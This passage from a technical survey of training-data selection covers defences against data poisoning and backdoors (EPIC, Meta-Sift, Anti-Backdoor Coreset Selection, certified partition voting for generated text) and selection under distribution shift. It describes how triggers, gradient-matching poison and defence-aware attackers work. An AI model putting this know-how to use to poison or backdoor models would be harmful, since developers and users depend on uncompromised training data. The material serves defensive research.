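The sifted sets worked well as reference sets. On a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, I-BAU cut the attack success rate from 97.43% to 10.65% with a sifted set and to 12.58% with a set known to be clean. With a random sample from the poisoned pool, the rate stayed at 96.55%.

Meta-Sift cannot replace an ordinary selector, though. It becomes less precise as the developer asks for more images. Zeng and colleagues say that it can reliably deliver about 5% of the pool, and that this is too little to train a model that performs well.

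### EPIC

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, developed a defence called EPIC, mainly for attacks that make a model misclassify one particular test image. The attacker makes small changes to a few training images, usually less than 1% of them, and leaves the labels correct. The attack needs no trigger. For it to work, training on the altered images has to push the model in the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label would:

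$$\nabla\ell(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here *x*_t is the target image, *y*_adv is the label the attacker wants for it, and the *m* images on the right are the poisoned ones.

Most of the poisoned images do not achieve this. In a set of 500 used against a network trained from scratch, only about 40 (8%) accounted for the attack's success, and the attack failed without them. The share rose to about 90% when the developer trained only the last layer of an existing network, because the attacker then has far fewer gradient values to match.

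Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of these effective images became isolated after a few epochs, before the attack had taken hold. Each one moves away from its own class towards the target's gradient, but since each starts from a different photograph, they do not move together. EPIC uses this isolation as follows:

1. Train on the whole pool for a short warm-up period.
2. Compute the gradient of the error on every example.
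3. In each class, choose a number of medoids. These are examples whose gradients act as centres, chosen to minimise the total distance from every example to its nearest centre.
4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid.
5. Drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
6. Continue training on the remaining examples, and repeat the search as training goes on.

The three medoids of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 40 are 2, 11 and 40. EPIC drops 40 because no other number is assigned to it. Greedy k-center would also pick out 40 early, but would keep it. If the pool also contained 41, the two distant points would share a medoid and EPIC would keep both.

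Yang and colleagues report that EPIC made several attacks of this kind ineffective with only a slight loss of ordinary performance, and ran 6.9 times as fast as the best earlier defence. Dropping the examples with the highest error or the lowest confidence removed more clean images and missed effective poison. EPIC is designed to leave ineffective poison in place, since such poison tends to form larger groups within its class. A large share of the poison could therefore remain even when the defence succeeds.

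### Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection

A backdoor usually gives the model an easy rule to learn, because the same trigger always goes with the same label. Zhao and Wressnegger observe that networks therefore become confident about poisoned images early in training but stay uncertain about many clean images for longer. Their method keeps the images whose predictions are most uncertain over many epochs.

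A simpler score, EL2N, already does part of this. It measures the distance between a model's predicted class probabilities and the label, encoded as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Summed over epochs, it stays low for images the model learns quickly. When Zhao and Wressnegger kept the images with high EL2N scores, the attack success rate under Blend was only 2–6%, and ordinary accuracy stayed high. Under WaNet, whose trigger slightly warps the image, the same method kept too many poisoned images and the attack often succeeded. The network learns that trigger more slowly, so the poisoned images stand out less.

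Uncertainty at a single moment was also unreliable. Entropy selection sometimes excluded nearly all the Blend poison but more often let in a lot of it, especially late in training, when the network had become confident about clean images too. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore average the entropy over *T* epochs:

$$\mathrm{CENT}(x_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{H_t(x_i)-\min_j H_t(x_j)}{\max_j H_t(x_j)-\min_j H_t(x_j)}$$

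Here *H*_t(*x*_i) is the entropy of the network's prediction for image *x*_i in epoch *t*. The fraction rescales each epoch's entropies to run from 0 to 1, so that no single epoch dominates the average. Suppose a clean image has rescaled entropies of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in three epochs, and a poisoned one has 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Choosing the image with the higher entropy in the last epoch would select the poisoned one. Choosing by cumulative entropy selects the clean one, because its average is 0.47 and the poisoned image's is 0.20.

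The full method has three phases:

1. **Warm-up.** The developer trains a network on the whole poisoned pool for 10 epochs. The average entropy of the images it classifies correctly becomes a threshold, and the number of images above this threshold becomes the size of the coreset.
2. **Selection.** For 40 more epochs, the developer trains the network on the whole pool, applies an "unlearning" step to the uncertain images, and adds each image's new entropy to its total. At the end, the images with the highest totals form the coreset.
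3. **Final training.** The developer trains a new network from scratch on the coreset alone.

The unlearning step makes the network even less certain about images that are probably clean. It takes every image with above-average entropy and trains the network towards a softened version of its label *y*. With *C* classes and a smoothing factor ε, the target probabilities are

$$z_c=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/C & \text{if } c=y\\ \varepsilon/C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

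With ε = 0.9 and ten classes, the labelled class gets 0.19 and every other class gets 0.09. The label is still the likeliest answer, but only just. To avoid ruining the network, the step minimises

$$\gamma\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,z;\theta)+\sum_j(\theta_j-\theta_j^{*})^2$$

where ℓ_CE is the usual classification error (cross-entropy) and θ* is the network before the step. The second term discourages large changes to the parameters. Poisoned images that the network already recognises confidently do not go through this step, so the gap between the two groups widens. This made little difference to Blend, which cumulative entropy could handle alone, but it was important for WaNet.

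The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the pool poisoned, averaged over five runs. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. Harvey, an earlier method by the same two researchers, had the lowest average attack success rate of the five other defences they tested.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, coreset | Attack success rate, coreset | Attack success rate, Harvey | Poisoning rate in the coreset |
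|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small coloured square) | 94.53% | 94.38% | 1.00% | 1.08% | 0.00% |
| Blend (faint second picture) | 94.49% | 94.62% | 0.77% | 0.92% | 0.00% |
| CLB (clean-label) | 94.46% | 94.51% | 0.88% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| IAB (trigger differs by image) | 94.53% | 94.30% | 1.22% | 2.01% | 0.01% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 94.02% | 94.13% | 0.89% | 1.79% | 0.20% |
| ISSBA (faint trigger, differs by image) | 94.51% | 94.66% | 1.22% | 1.26% | 0.00% |
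| LF (smooth, low-frequency pattern) | 94.70% | 94.06% | 3.04% | 39.63% | 0.19% |
| A-Blend (Blend made harder to separate) | 94.02% | 94.37% | 5.71% | 75.42% | 0.54% |

The coresets held between 54% and 58% of the images. Under A-Blend, about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images, or roughly 6%, were kept in the coreset. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the method reached 94.77% accuracy, compared with 94.64% for training on the full dataset. Selection and final training together took slightly less time than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and 25% more on Tiny ImageNet.

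Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the coreset. When Zhao and Wressnegger fixed it at 30% of CIFAR-10, accuracy under Blend fell to about 91%. On Tiny ImageNet, the automatic rule kept 82% of the images, and accuracy was 61.11%. Including misclassified images when calculating the threshold cut the coreset to 49% and accuracy to 38.53%.

The method works less well outside image classification. In a test on film reviews, a backdoor triggered by sentence structure still succeeded 12.7% of the time, slightly more often than with SEEP, a defence for text classifiers. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that they have no theory to explain when the method will work.

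### Poison without the expected signature

EPIC and Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection use nearly opposite signs to detect poison. EPIC drops examples whose gradients are unlike any others, while the coreset method drops examples that the network learns quickly and confidently, however many there are.

Ordinary backdoors such as BadNets and Blend probably violate EPIC's assumption. Their poisoned images share a trigger and a label, so their gradients should be similar. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the gradients of images poisoned by Blend were nearly perpendicular to those of clean images, which is consistent with the poisoned images forming a separate group. EPIC would keep that group unless some of its members were isolated. Yang and colleagues included one backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent, but it relies on matching gradients in the same way as the attacks without triggers.

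Cumulative entropy is poorly suited to filtering out those attacks. Yang and colleagues found effective poison in the middle of a class at some stages of training and at its edge at others, so the poison should not be consistently easy or hard for the network to classify. A coreset of the most uncertain half of the examples might exclude only some of it. Zhao and Wressnegger tested only backdoors, so the effect on these other attacks is unknown.

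Wrong labels are a clearer problem for this kind of rule, because mislabelled images tend to be hard to learn. One of the automated tools in the Meta-Sift study treated low error early in training as a sign of poison and kept the images with the highest errors. When 20% of the pool was mislabelled, about 90% of the images it selected were mislabelled. Cumulative entropy differs from early error, and a coreset of half the pool is much less selective than that test, but there is still a risk of favouring mislabelled images. Geometric Median Matching had its best results on mislabelled images.

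A developer might therefore want to filter out both mislabelled and backdoor images, but the rules for doing so can conflict. Coverage-centric coreset selection discards the hardest examples to remove wrong labels, which leaves the easily learned backdoor images in place. Meta-Sift doesn't have to choose between discarding hard examples and discarding easy ones, because a model trained on clean data should have trouble with both mislabelled images and images with a trigger. However, it handles both only for a small part of the pool.

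### Attackers who know the defence

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift against an attacker who knew the method and had the whole training set. In one test, the attacker altered the poisoned images until a model trained on clean data made almost no error on them. In another, the attacker altered them to get high weights from networks that Meta-Sift had already trained. Those networks would have selected only poisoned images for the target class. But when Meta-Sift trained new networks on the altered pool, all 1,000 images it selected were clean in both tests.

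The alterations also disabled some of the attacks. Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, succeeded 100% of the time before the changes and less than 10% of the time afterwards, even with no defence. BadNets still succeeded about 90% of the time, so the BadNets results are better evidence that Meta-Sift can resist an informed attacker. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small size of the sifted set helps, because a poisoned image has to outrank most of the clean images to be selected.

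Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection was tested against more varied attacks. In one, the attacker put the backdoor into the images with the highest cumulative entropy. In another, the attacker gave half of the poisoned images random labels, which makes them harder to learn but also weakens the attack. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Most uncertain images poisoned, coreset | Half the labels random, no defence | Half the labels random, coreset |
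|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.31% | 73.24% | 16.63% |
| Blend | 1.80% | 64.68% | 9.74% |
| IAB | 3.58% | 71.25% | 30.03% |
| WaNet | 6.44% | 78.56% | 8.69% |
| ISSBA | 1.27% | 65.94% | 18.65% |
| LF | 8.20% | 71.36% | 23.99% |
| A-Blend | 11.69% | 33.14% | 15.69% |

Zhao and Wressnegger consider a defence to have failed only if the attack succeeds more than half the time, and the method passed every test by that standard. However, a 30% success rate may still be enough for an attacker. Other strategies succeeded less often, with rates of at most 2.1% when the attacker mixed several triggers and below 5% on average when all the poisoned images came from one class.

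Zhi and colleagues' attack on active learning made poisoned images look uncertain, and the coreset method selects uncertain images. But the active-learning selector favoured the poisoned images only when the attacker knew the classifier's parameters. An attacker who only poisons the data cannot know the parameters of the network that later computes cumulative entropy, and would have to keep the images uncertain through 40 epochs of training on them. Neither study tested this kind of attack against the coreset method.

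### Guarantees from splitting and voting

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack. Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, gives a mathematical guarantee instead. As Ghitu and Wicker (2026) describe in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, the developer splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

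Each record belongs to only one part, so adding or removing a record can change only one model and therefore only one vote. The proof assumes the worst, which is that a single changed record gives the attacker full control of that vote. If the winning answer has *V*₁ votes and the runner-up has *V*₂, then *k* changes cannot alter the result as long as

$$V_1-V_2\;\ge\;2k+1$$

The factor of 2 is there because moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap by two. Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 31 vote for "aeroplane", 14 for "ship" and 5 for "truck". The margin is 17, so the prediction is safe against eight changes. Eight changes could narrow the vote to 23 to 22, and a ninth could make it 22 to 23.

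Replacing a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The developer also has to assign each record to a part by a rule that depends only on that record. If the records were instead sorted and cut into 50 equal pieces, one new record near the top could push others across every boundary.

The guarantee does not require a clean pool. If the attacker planted at most eight records, the photograph gets the same label it would have had without them. That label may still be wrong, and another photograph with a narrower margin may have no protection.

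Guaranteeing a prediction against more changes requires more models. Fifty models cannot guarantee a prediction against more than 24 changes, even if they all agree. To guarantee a prediction against the 1,000 planted documents in the pool of 1,000,000, a developer would need at least 2,001 models, each trained on about 500 documents.

### Guarantees for generated text

A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the third. Ordinary partition guarantees also count every change as a failure, even though a reply that starts with "To" instead of "You" may be just as good.

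Ghitu and Wicker call a reply stable if an attacker cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if the attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful output. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes how many votes the attacker would have to move to make a chosen token win.

Suppose the 50 votes above are for the next word of a reply, and the harmful word has only five. The attacker does best by moving votes to it from the leader. After 12 moves, the leader would still be ahead by 19 to 17, so changing 12 or fewer votes cannot make the models produce the harmful word. The ordinary rule guarantees only that the winning word stays ahead after up to eight changes. For longer outputs, the method has to combine such bounds over several tokens or have the models vote on whole phrases.

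Ghitu and Wicker certified validity against nine changes in more than 90% of cases, over stretches of at least 20 tokens. They also obtained guarantees for a model's calls to outside software when an attacker could modify up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens. In tests with actual backdoors, voting cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

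Running many models for every reply is slow. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantees. They also cover only the data the developer has split, so if all the models start from the same pretrained model, poison in its pretraining data can affect every vote.

### Selecting before splitting

The same problem arises if a developer selects a subset from the whole pool and then splits it. The vote margin limits the effect of changes to the selected subset, but the attacker changes the pool, where one planted record can change many of the selector's decisions.

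Suppose a developer selects 50,000 documents from the pool of 1,000,000 with equal quotas for 100 clusters, then divides them among 50 models. An attacker adds one document so far from the others that it takes over one of the 100 cluster centres, causing two genuine clusters to merge. Those two clusters supplied 500 documents each before the merge. Together they now supply about 505, and the other clusters make up the difference, so about 500 documents in the subset are replaced.

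Across the 50 parts, the swap replaces roughly ten documents in each model's training data. The worst-case proof assumes the attacker controls the vote of every model whose part has changed, which is now all 50, so the guarantee falls from eight changes to none. The proof no longer rules out one document controlling the prediction, though this does not mean that one really could, since most of the swapped documents are genuine.

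The effect of selection depends on how many selected records one change in the pool can affect. If that number is at most *c*, then *k* changes to the pool cause at most *ck* changes to the subset, and the condition becomes

$$V_1-V_2\;\ge\;2ck+1$$

A filter that judges each record separately, such as a minimum length, has *c* = 1, so the margin of 17 still covers eight planted records. A selector that keeps a fixed number of records by a fixed score has *c* = 2, because a planted record that gets in pushes another one out, and the margin then covers only four. If the score comes from a model trained on the pool, as it does in LESS, one record could change the whole ranking, and *c* may be as large as the subset. CONCERT's combined ranking has the same weakness when one of its scores depends on such a model.

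The developer can restore the full guarantee by splitting the pool first and running a separate selector inside each part, without information from the other parts. The selectors can share an embedding model if it was trained on data outside the pool, but sharing a quality classifier trained on the pool would let poisoned examples in one part affect selection in the others.

Meta-Sift, EPIC and Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection all train on the data they sift, so they too would have to run inside each part, which could make poison harder to find. If a developer split CIFAR-10 into 50 parts with 5% of it poisoned, each part would hold about 50 poisoned images. Zhao and Wressnegger found that after lowering the poisoning rate to 1%, or 500 images, the network learned the trigger more slowly and slightly more poison could enter the coreset.

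## When deployment differs from the pool

A subset with no poisoned examples can still produce a model that fails its users, because developers usually test a model on data that resemble the pool. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the examples in a pool and another makes up 5%, but the two groups are equally common in deployment. A developer trains a model on each of two subsets and measures these errors.

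| Subset | Error on the common group | Error on the rare group | Average error on the pool | Average error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 30% | 5.3% | 17% |
| B | 6% | 12% | 6.3% | 9% |

The model trained on subset A has an error rate one percentage point lower on the pool but nearly twice as high in deployment. The developer can't predict this from the total number of mistakes. In a test set of 1,000 examples from the pool, the model makes 53 mistakes, and the developer would need to know which group each example belongs to to see that 15 of them fall among the 50 rare examples.

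A much smaller shift would reverse the order. If the rare group makes up a share β of the inputs, the average error is 4 + 26β per cent for A and 6 + 6β per cent for B. These are equal at β = 0.1, so B is the better choice once the rare group's share more than doubles.

### Coresets and spurious correlations

Rare groups often come from a spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying this problem, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A model can do well on such data by recognising the background, but it will then tend to misclassify a duck on grass.

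Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested whether selection strengthens or weakens spurious correlations. They used ten image and text datasets and five scores. Three scores come from training a model on the pool: EL2N, the forgetting score and the entropy of the model's predictions. The other two measure an example's distance from the nearest k-means centre or from its class average. For each score, they compared random sampling with keeping the hardest examples, the easiest, those nearest the median, or a stratified sample like the one in coverage-centric selection. They balanced the classes in every subset and trained all the models for the same number of steps.

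They measure the correlation that remains in a subset by comparing how often a feature *a* appears in a class *y* with how often it appears overall:

$$\text{bias level}=\max_{y,a}\frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a)}$$

If Waterbirds had equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, half of its pictures would show water, and the bias level would be 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Without any correlation, it would be 1. For two classes of equal size, its maximum is 2, which occurs when some feature appears in only one class.

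UrbanCars-C is a set of car pictures in which certain objects usually appear beside certain types of car. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 10% of it by embedding distance from the nearest cluster centre, the bias level was 1.92 or 1.93 under every rule, compared with 1.92 for a random subset. When they selected by EL2N instead, it was 1.54 for the hardest examples and 2.0 for the easiest. In the easiest tenth of the data, at least one kind of object appeared almost exclusively beside one type of car. A likely reason for this difference is that a model learns the correlation first and is slow to learn the pictures that contradict it, so those pictures count as hard under scores based on training.

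A lower bias level often but not always improved worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for models trained on 40% of each dataset. The "equal groups" column is for models trained on random samples with the same number of examples from each group, as far as the data allowed. Drawing these samples requires group labels.

| Dataset | Random | Equal groups | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N |
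|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (digits) | 62.0 | 84.4 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| UrbanCars-A (several features) | 16.8 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 7.2 |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 15.6 |
| UrbanCars-C (objects) | 52.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 58.6 |
| NICO (photographs) | 44.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 43.2 |
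| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 60.5 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9 | 71.1 | 38.3 | 79.0 |

Selecting the hardest examples beat random sampling on six datasets, tied on one, and did worse by 14 to 21 points on the other three. Selecting the easiest examples did worse than random sampling on every dataset except CelebA, where it gave the best result and selecting the hardest gave the worst. Even selecting equal groups, which Dharmasiri and colleagues describe as an upper bound, did worse than random sampling on three datasets. A developer who doesn't know the groups therefore can't rely on difficulty to find the groups that matter.

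Selecting hard examples beat random sampling only when the subset contained more than about 10% of the data on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and more than about 40% on MetaShift and CivilComments. In smaller subsets, selecting the hardest examples still gave the lowest bias level of any selection rule, but worst-group accuracy was poor.

To find out why, the researchers fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only which ones they took. All the subsets then had the same bias level, yet taking the hardest examples from each group gave worst-group accuracy no higher than taking random or easy ones, and often lower. The hardest examples include mislabelled pictures and others too unusual to help the model. Leaving out the hardest 3% raised worst-group accuracy on subsets of 2% and 5% of Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, although it also raised the bias level.

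Small subsets of easy examples have the same fault as subset A. On most of the datasets, they gave higher average accuracy than hard examples but much lower worst-group accuracy than random sampling. Dharmasiri and colleagues advise developers without group labels to select hard examples, and to make the subset large enough that its average accuracy at least matches that of a random subset of the same size. Developers can check this without group labels. The check can detect when a subset of hard examples is too small, but a subset of easy examples could also pass it.

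### Gaps between classes

When the groups are the classes themselves, the developer already has the labels. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured how several pruning methods affect accuracy on each class. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which the predicted probability of the correct label varies most during training. With a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-100, it had arguably the best average accuracy of all the methods but very poor accuracy on the worst classes. By the time it had cut the dataset to 10% of its original size, it had removed some classes entirely. It removed the most images from classes that were already difficult for the network, so the easier classes kept the average high.

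Other methods did less damage. EL2N and a related gradient-based score left smaller gaps between classes, and several methods slightly improved on training with all the data. Vysogorets and colleagues still consider all of them poor at protecting the worst-performing classes, but their evidence that pruning widens the gaps is strongest for Dynamic Uncertainty.

They illustrate the problem with two classes of points on a line. One is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The model chooses a threshold and assigns every point above it to the second class. If the classes are equally large, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Moving the threshold to −1/3 gives both classes an error of 9.1%. This lowers the wide class's error by three percentage points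 but raises the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

Training will find this second threshold if the class sizes *n*₀ and *n*₁ are in proportion to the standard deviations:

$$\frac{n_0}{n_1}=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

Here the developer should keep twice as many points from the wide class as from the narrow one, chosen at random. A selector might instead discard the points closest to each class's centre because they are easy. This removes more of the narrow class, so the class sizes change in the right direction. But the error on the wide class barely improves, because all the points near the threshold remain in their old proportions, and those points determine where training puts the threshold.

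For real images, the spread of a class is hard to measure, so DRoP uses the class's error instead. The developer trains a model on the whole dataset and measures its accuracy *r*_k on held-out examples of each class *k*. To keep a share *d* of the dataset, the developer keeps this share of class *k*:

$$d_k=\frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_k\frac{N_k}{N}(1-r_k)$$

*N*_k is the size of the class and *N* the size of the dataset. Suppose three classes have 1,000 examples each and the model's errors on them are 10%, 20% and 50%. With a budget of 1,200, DRoP keeps 150, 300 and 750 examples, chosen at random within each class. With a budget of 2,000, the formula would require 1,250 examples from the hardest class. DRoP keeps all 1,000 and divides the shortfall of 250 between the other two classes in proportion to their errors, for totals of 333 and 667.

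When Vysogorets and colleagues used this rule to discard half of CIFAR-100, VGG-19's accuracy on its worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while its average accuracy fell by less than 6%. Keeping all the data and giving high-error classes more weight in training raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. Part of the benefit comes from choosing examples at random within each class. When they kept the class sizes that an ordinary pruning method had produced but chose the examples at random, worst-class accuracy was often higher than with the examples the method had chosen.

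On Waterbirds, the same approach performed about as well as several methods that are more elaborate and train on the full dataset. Its average accuracy fell sharply when the subset contained 40% of the data or less. That average weights groups by their original shares, so it penalises a subset that favours rare groups, just as the pool average penalised subset B.

DRoP needs a label for every group it is meant to protect. It also treats high error the same way regardless of its cause. If a class has a high error because many of its labels are wrong, DRoP will keep more of that class, including the mislabeled examples.

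### Selecting for a named target

A developer who knows what the model will do can select for that use instead. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, do this with word frequencies. If *Q*(*w*) is the share of words in a test that are the word *w*, and *P*(*w*) is the same share in the training data, the unigram cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P)=-\sum_{w}Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

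The cross-entropy between a test and the training data is lowest when both use words with the same frequencies. Suppose three quarters of the words in a test are "cell" and the rest are "goal". The cross-entropy is 1 bit if the training data use the two words equally often, and 0.81 bits if they use them in the same proportions as the test.

Kim and colleagues first compared three web datasets by training a model with 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of each. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, which contains pages that a classifier rated as educational, scored 73.7% on a test of school science questions, compared with 60.8% for C4, an older collection with simpler filtering. On HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, C4 came first with 49.0% and FineWeb-Edu last with 46.6%. FineWeb-Edu also came last at predicting the final word of passages from fiction. A dataset with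 a reputation for quality can therefore be the wrong choice for a particular use. On all ten main tests, the dataset with the lower cross-entropy did better.

These datasets differ in more than their vocabulary, so the researchers also selected within a single dataset. Their filter calculates how removing each document would change the cross-entropy, and discards the documents that raise it most. They kept the best 20% of documents for seven target tests, mostly of science and common sense, and trained new models on 70 billion tokens. They compared the filter with random selection and two other selectors that had the same target. DSIR samples documents whose words and word pairs resemble the target's, and BETR ranks documents by embedding similarity to the test questions. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of models with 3.33 billion parameters over three training runs.

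| Source of documents | Tests | Random | UCE filter | DSIR | BETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Seven targets | 62.95 | 66.26 | 63.01 | 65.53 |
| DCLM | Four others | 48.75 | 49.56 | 46.23 | 43.65 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Seven targets | 62.80 | 64.64 | 62.77 | 63.19 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Four others | 44.85 | 45.61 | 43.39 | 41.07 |

The filter raised accuracy on the seven target tests by two to three points and left accuracy on the other four close to that of random selection. If users moved from the target tasks to the other four, the developer would lose the benefit of selection but do no worse than with random documents. With BETR, the same change would lower accuracy by four to five points.

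Most of BETR's loss came from the test on passages from fiction, where it scored 10 to 19 points below random selection. On the other three tests, it stayed within 2.3 points of random selection. Selecting for a target can therefore damage one ability and leave others intact, and a developer who doesn't test that ability won't notice. Kim and colleagues attribute much of DSIR's loss on the fiction test to its preference for short documents, which has little to do with the target.

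The figures probably understate how much a change of use could matter, because the four other tests share about 60% of their word use with the seven targets, and many real uses would share less. Word frequencies also miss some abilities entirely. On a grammar test, the model trained on the web dataset with the lowest cross-entropy scored 61.0%, while the models trained on the other two scored above 80%. The gains on the target tests are a best case, since the filter used word frequencies from the same tests that measured its success.

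A developer can rank the documents again when the use changes, but only if the pool still exists. A developer who stored only the selected fifth would have no other documents to choose from.

### What an "educational" score measures

FineWeb-Edu selects web pages for educational quality, which no test defines exactly. A large language model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and the developers trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades. Anything that raises the grade without making a page more educational therefore becomes part of what the classifier selects for.

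In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested one such influence. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. They then scored the originals and the rewrites with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected at 3 before rewriting, accepted after |
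|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts documents that scored 2 or less before rewriting and passed a threshold of 3 afterward. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead of 6%.

In a separate test, rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score in all 26 subject areas. The original scores also differed widely between subjects, with science near the top. Keeping only pages that score 3 or more therefore changes the mix of subjects as well as the style, and may leave little text on the subjects users ask about.

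The original grades are part of the problem. Three students graded each of 100 documents by the same written criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

The experiment didn't include training a model, so it doesn't show how much this matters to a trained one. Some rewritten pages may also deserve their higher scores, since clearer text can be easier to learn from, and the rewriting could have introduced errors or removed clutter. But the result gives developers reason to check which subjects and styles filtering by a quality score removes before they rely on it.

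### Selected data that carried over to other tasks

Selecting for several tasks at once may make a subset more widely useful. *ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that answer questions about images. It calculates LESS influence scores separately for each target task, gives a record one vote for every task on which it ranks in the top 20%, and keeps the records with the most votes. A record that is extremely useful for one task but useless for the rest gets only one vote, so one task cannot dominate the choice as MMLU did with LESS.

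Wu and colleagues selected 20% of a dataset of 665,000 records. Averaged over the target tasks, a model trained on this subset retained 98.6% of the performance of a model trained on the full dataset, compared with 95.8% for a random 20%. On tasks that were not used in the selection, the model trained on the selected subset achieved between 95.5% and 113.9% of the full-dataset model's performance.

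This is good evidence that selecting data for some tasks need not ruin performance on others, but weaker evidence that the selection itself helped on the new tasks, because a random subset of this dataset already retained most of the performance on the original tasks. The new tasks also involved questions about images, as the original ones did. The same caution applies to the word-frequency filter, because its results on the four other tests stayed close to those of random documents.

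### Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection

DRoP needs group labels, and the word-frequency filter needs a target. A developer may have neither and know only that the inputs will change somewhat. *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift* (Tanaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that accounts for every change up to a chosen size.

Covariate shift makes some inputs more common and others less, which the developer can represent by giving each example *x*_i a weight:

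$$w_i=\frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x_i)}$$

A weight of 2 means that inputs like this one are twice as common in deployment. If nothing changes, every weight is 1. The method considers all weightings within a distance ρ of that point, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences:

$$\mathcal{W}_\rho=\{w:\lVert w-\mathbf{1}\rVert_2\le\rho\}$$

The aim is to find the subset *S* of size *k* whose error is lowest under the worst weighting:

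$$\min_{S\subset T,\;|S|=k}\;\;\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}_\rho,\;w'\in\mathcal{W}_{\rho'}}\;\frac{\sum_i w'_i\,\mathbf{1}[\theta^{S}_{w}\text{ misclassifies }x'_i]}{\sum_i w'_i}$$

Here *T* is the pool, θ^S_w is the model trained on *S* with weights *w*, and the *x*′_i are separate validation examples with weights *w*′. The developer sets a distance ρ for *w* and a distance ρ′ for *w*′.

Solving this directly would mean training a model for every subset and every weighting. Tanaka and colleagues instead train one model on the whole pool and calculate how much worse any retrained model could be:

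1. Train a classifier on the whole pool with equal weights. Its parameters are β, and its prediction for an input *x* is the sign of β^⊤φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is a list of features.
2. For a candidate subset, calculate the largest possible duality gap *G* over the allowed weightings. This is the training objective at β minus a lower limit on the best value that retraining could reach.
3. Use *G* to limit how far retraining could move the parameters. If λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters, the new parameters lie within √(2*G*/λ) of the old ones.
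4. Count the validation examples that every model within this range classifies correctly. An example with label *y*, which is 1 or −1, qualifies if

$$y\,\beta^{\top}\varphi(x)>\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert\sqrt{2G/\lambda}$$

5. Assume that the model gets every other validation example wrong, and give those examples as much weight as the distance ρ′ allows.

If a share *c* of the *n*′ validation examples passes the test in step 4, the bound simplifies to

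$$\text{worst error}\;\le\;(1-c)+\frac{\rho'}{\sqrt{n'}}\sqrt{c\,(1-c)}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 validation examples pass. The bound is 10% if the validation weights cannot change, 14.7% if they can change by a distance of 5, and 19.5% if they can change by a distance of 10.

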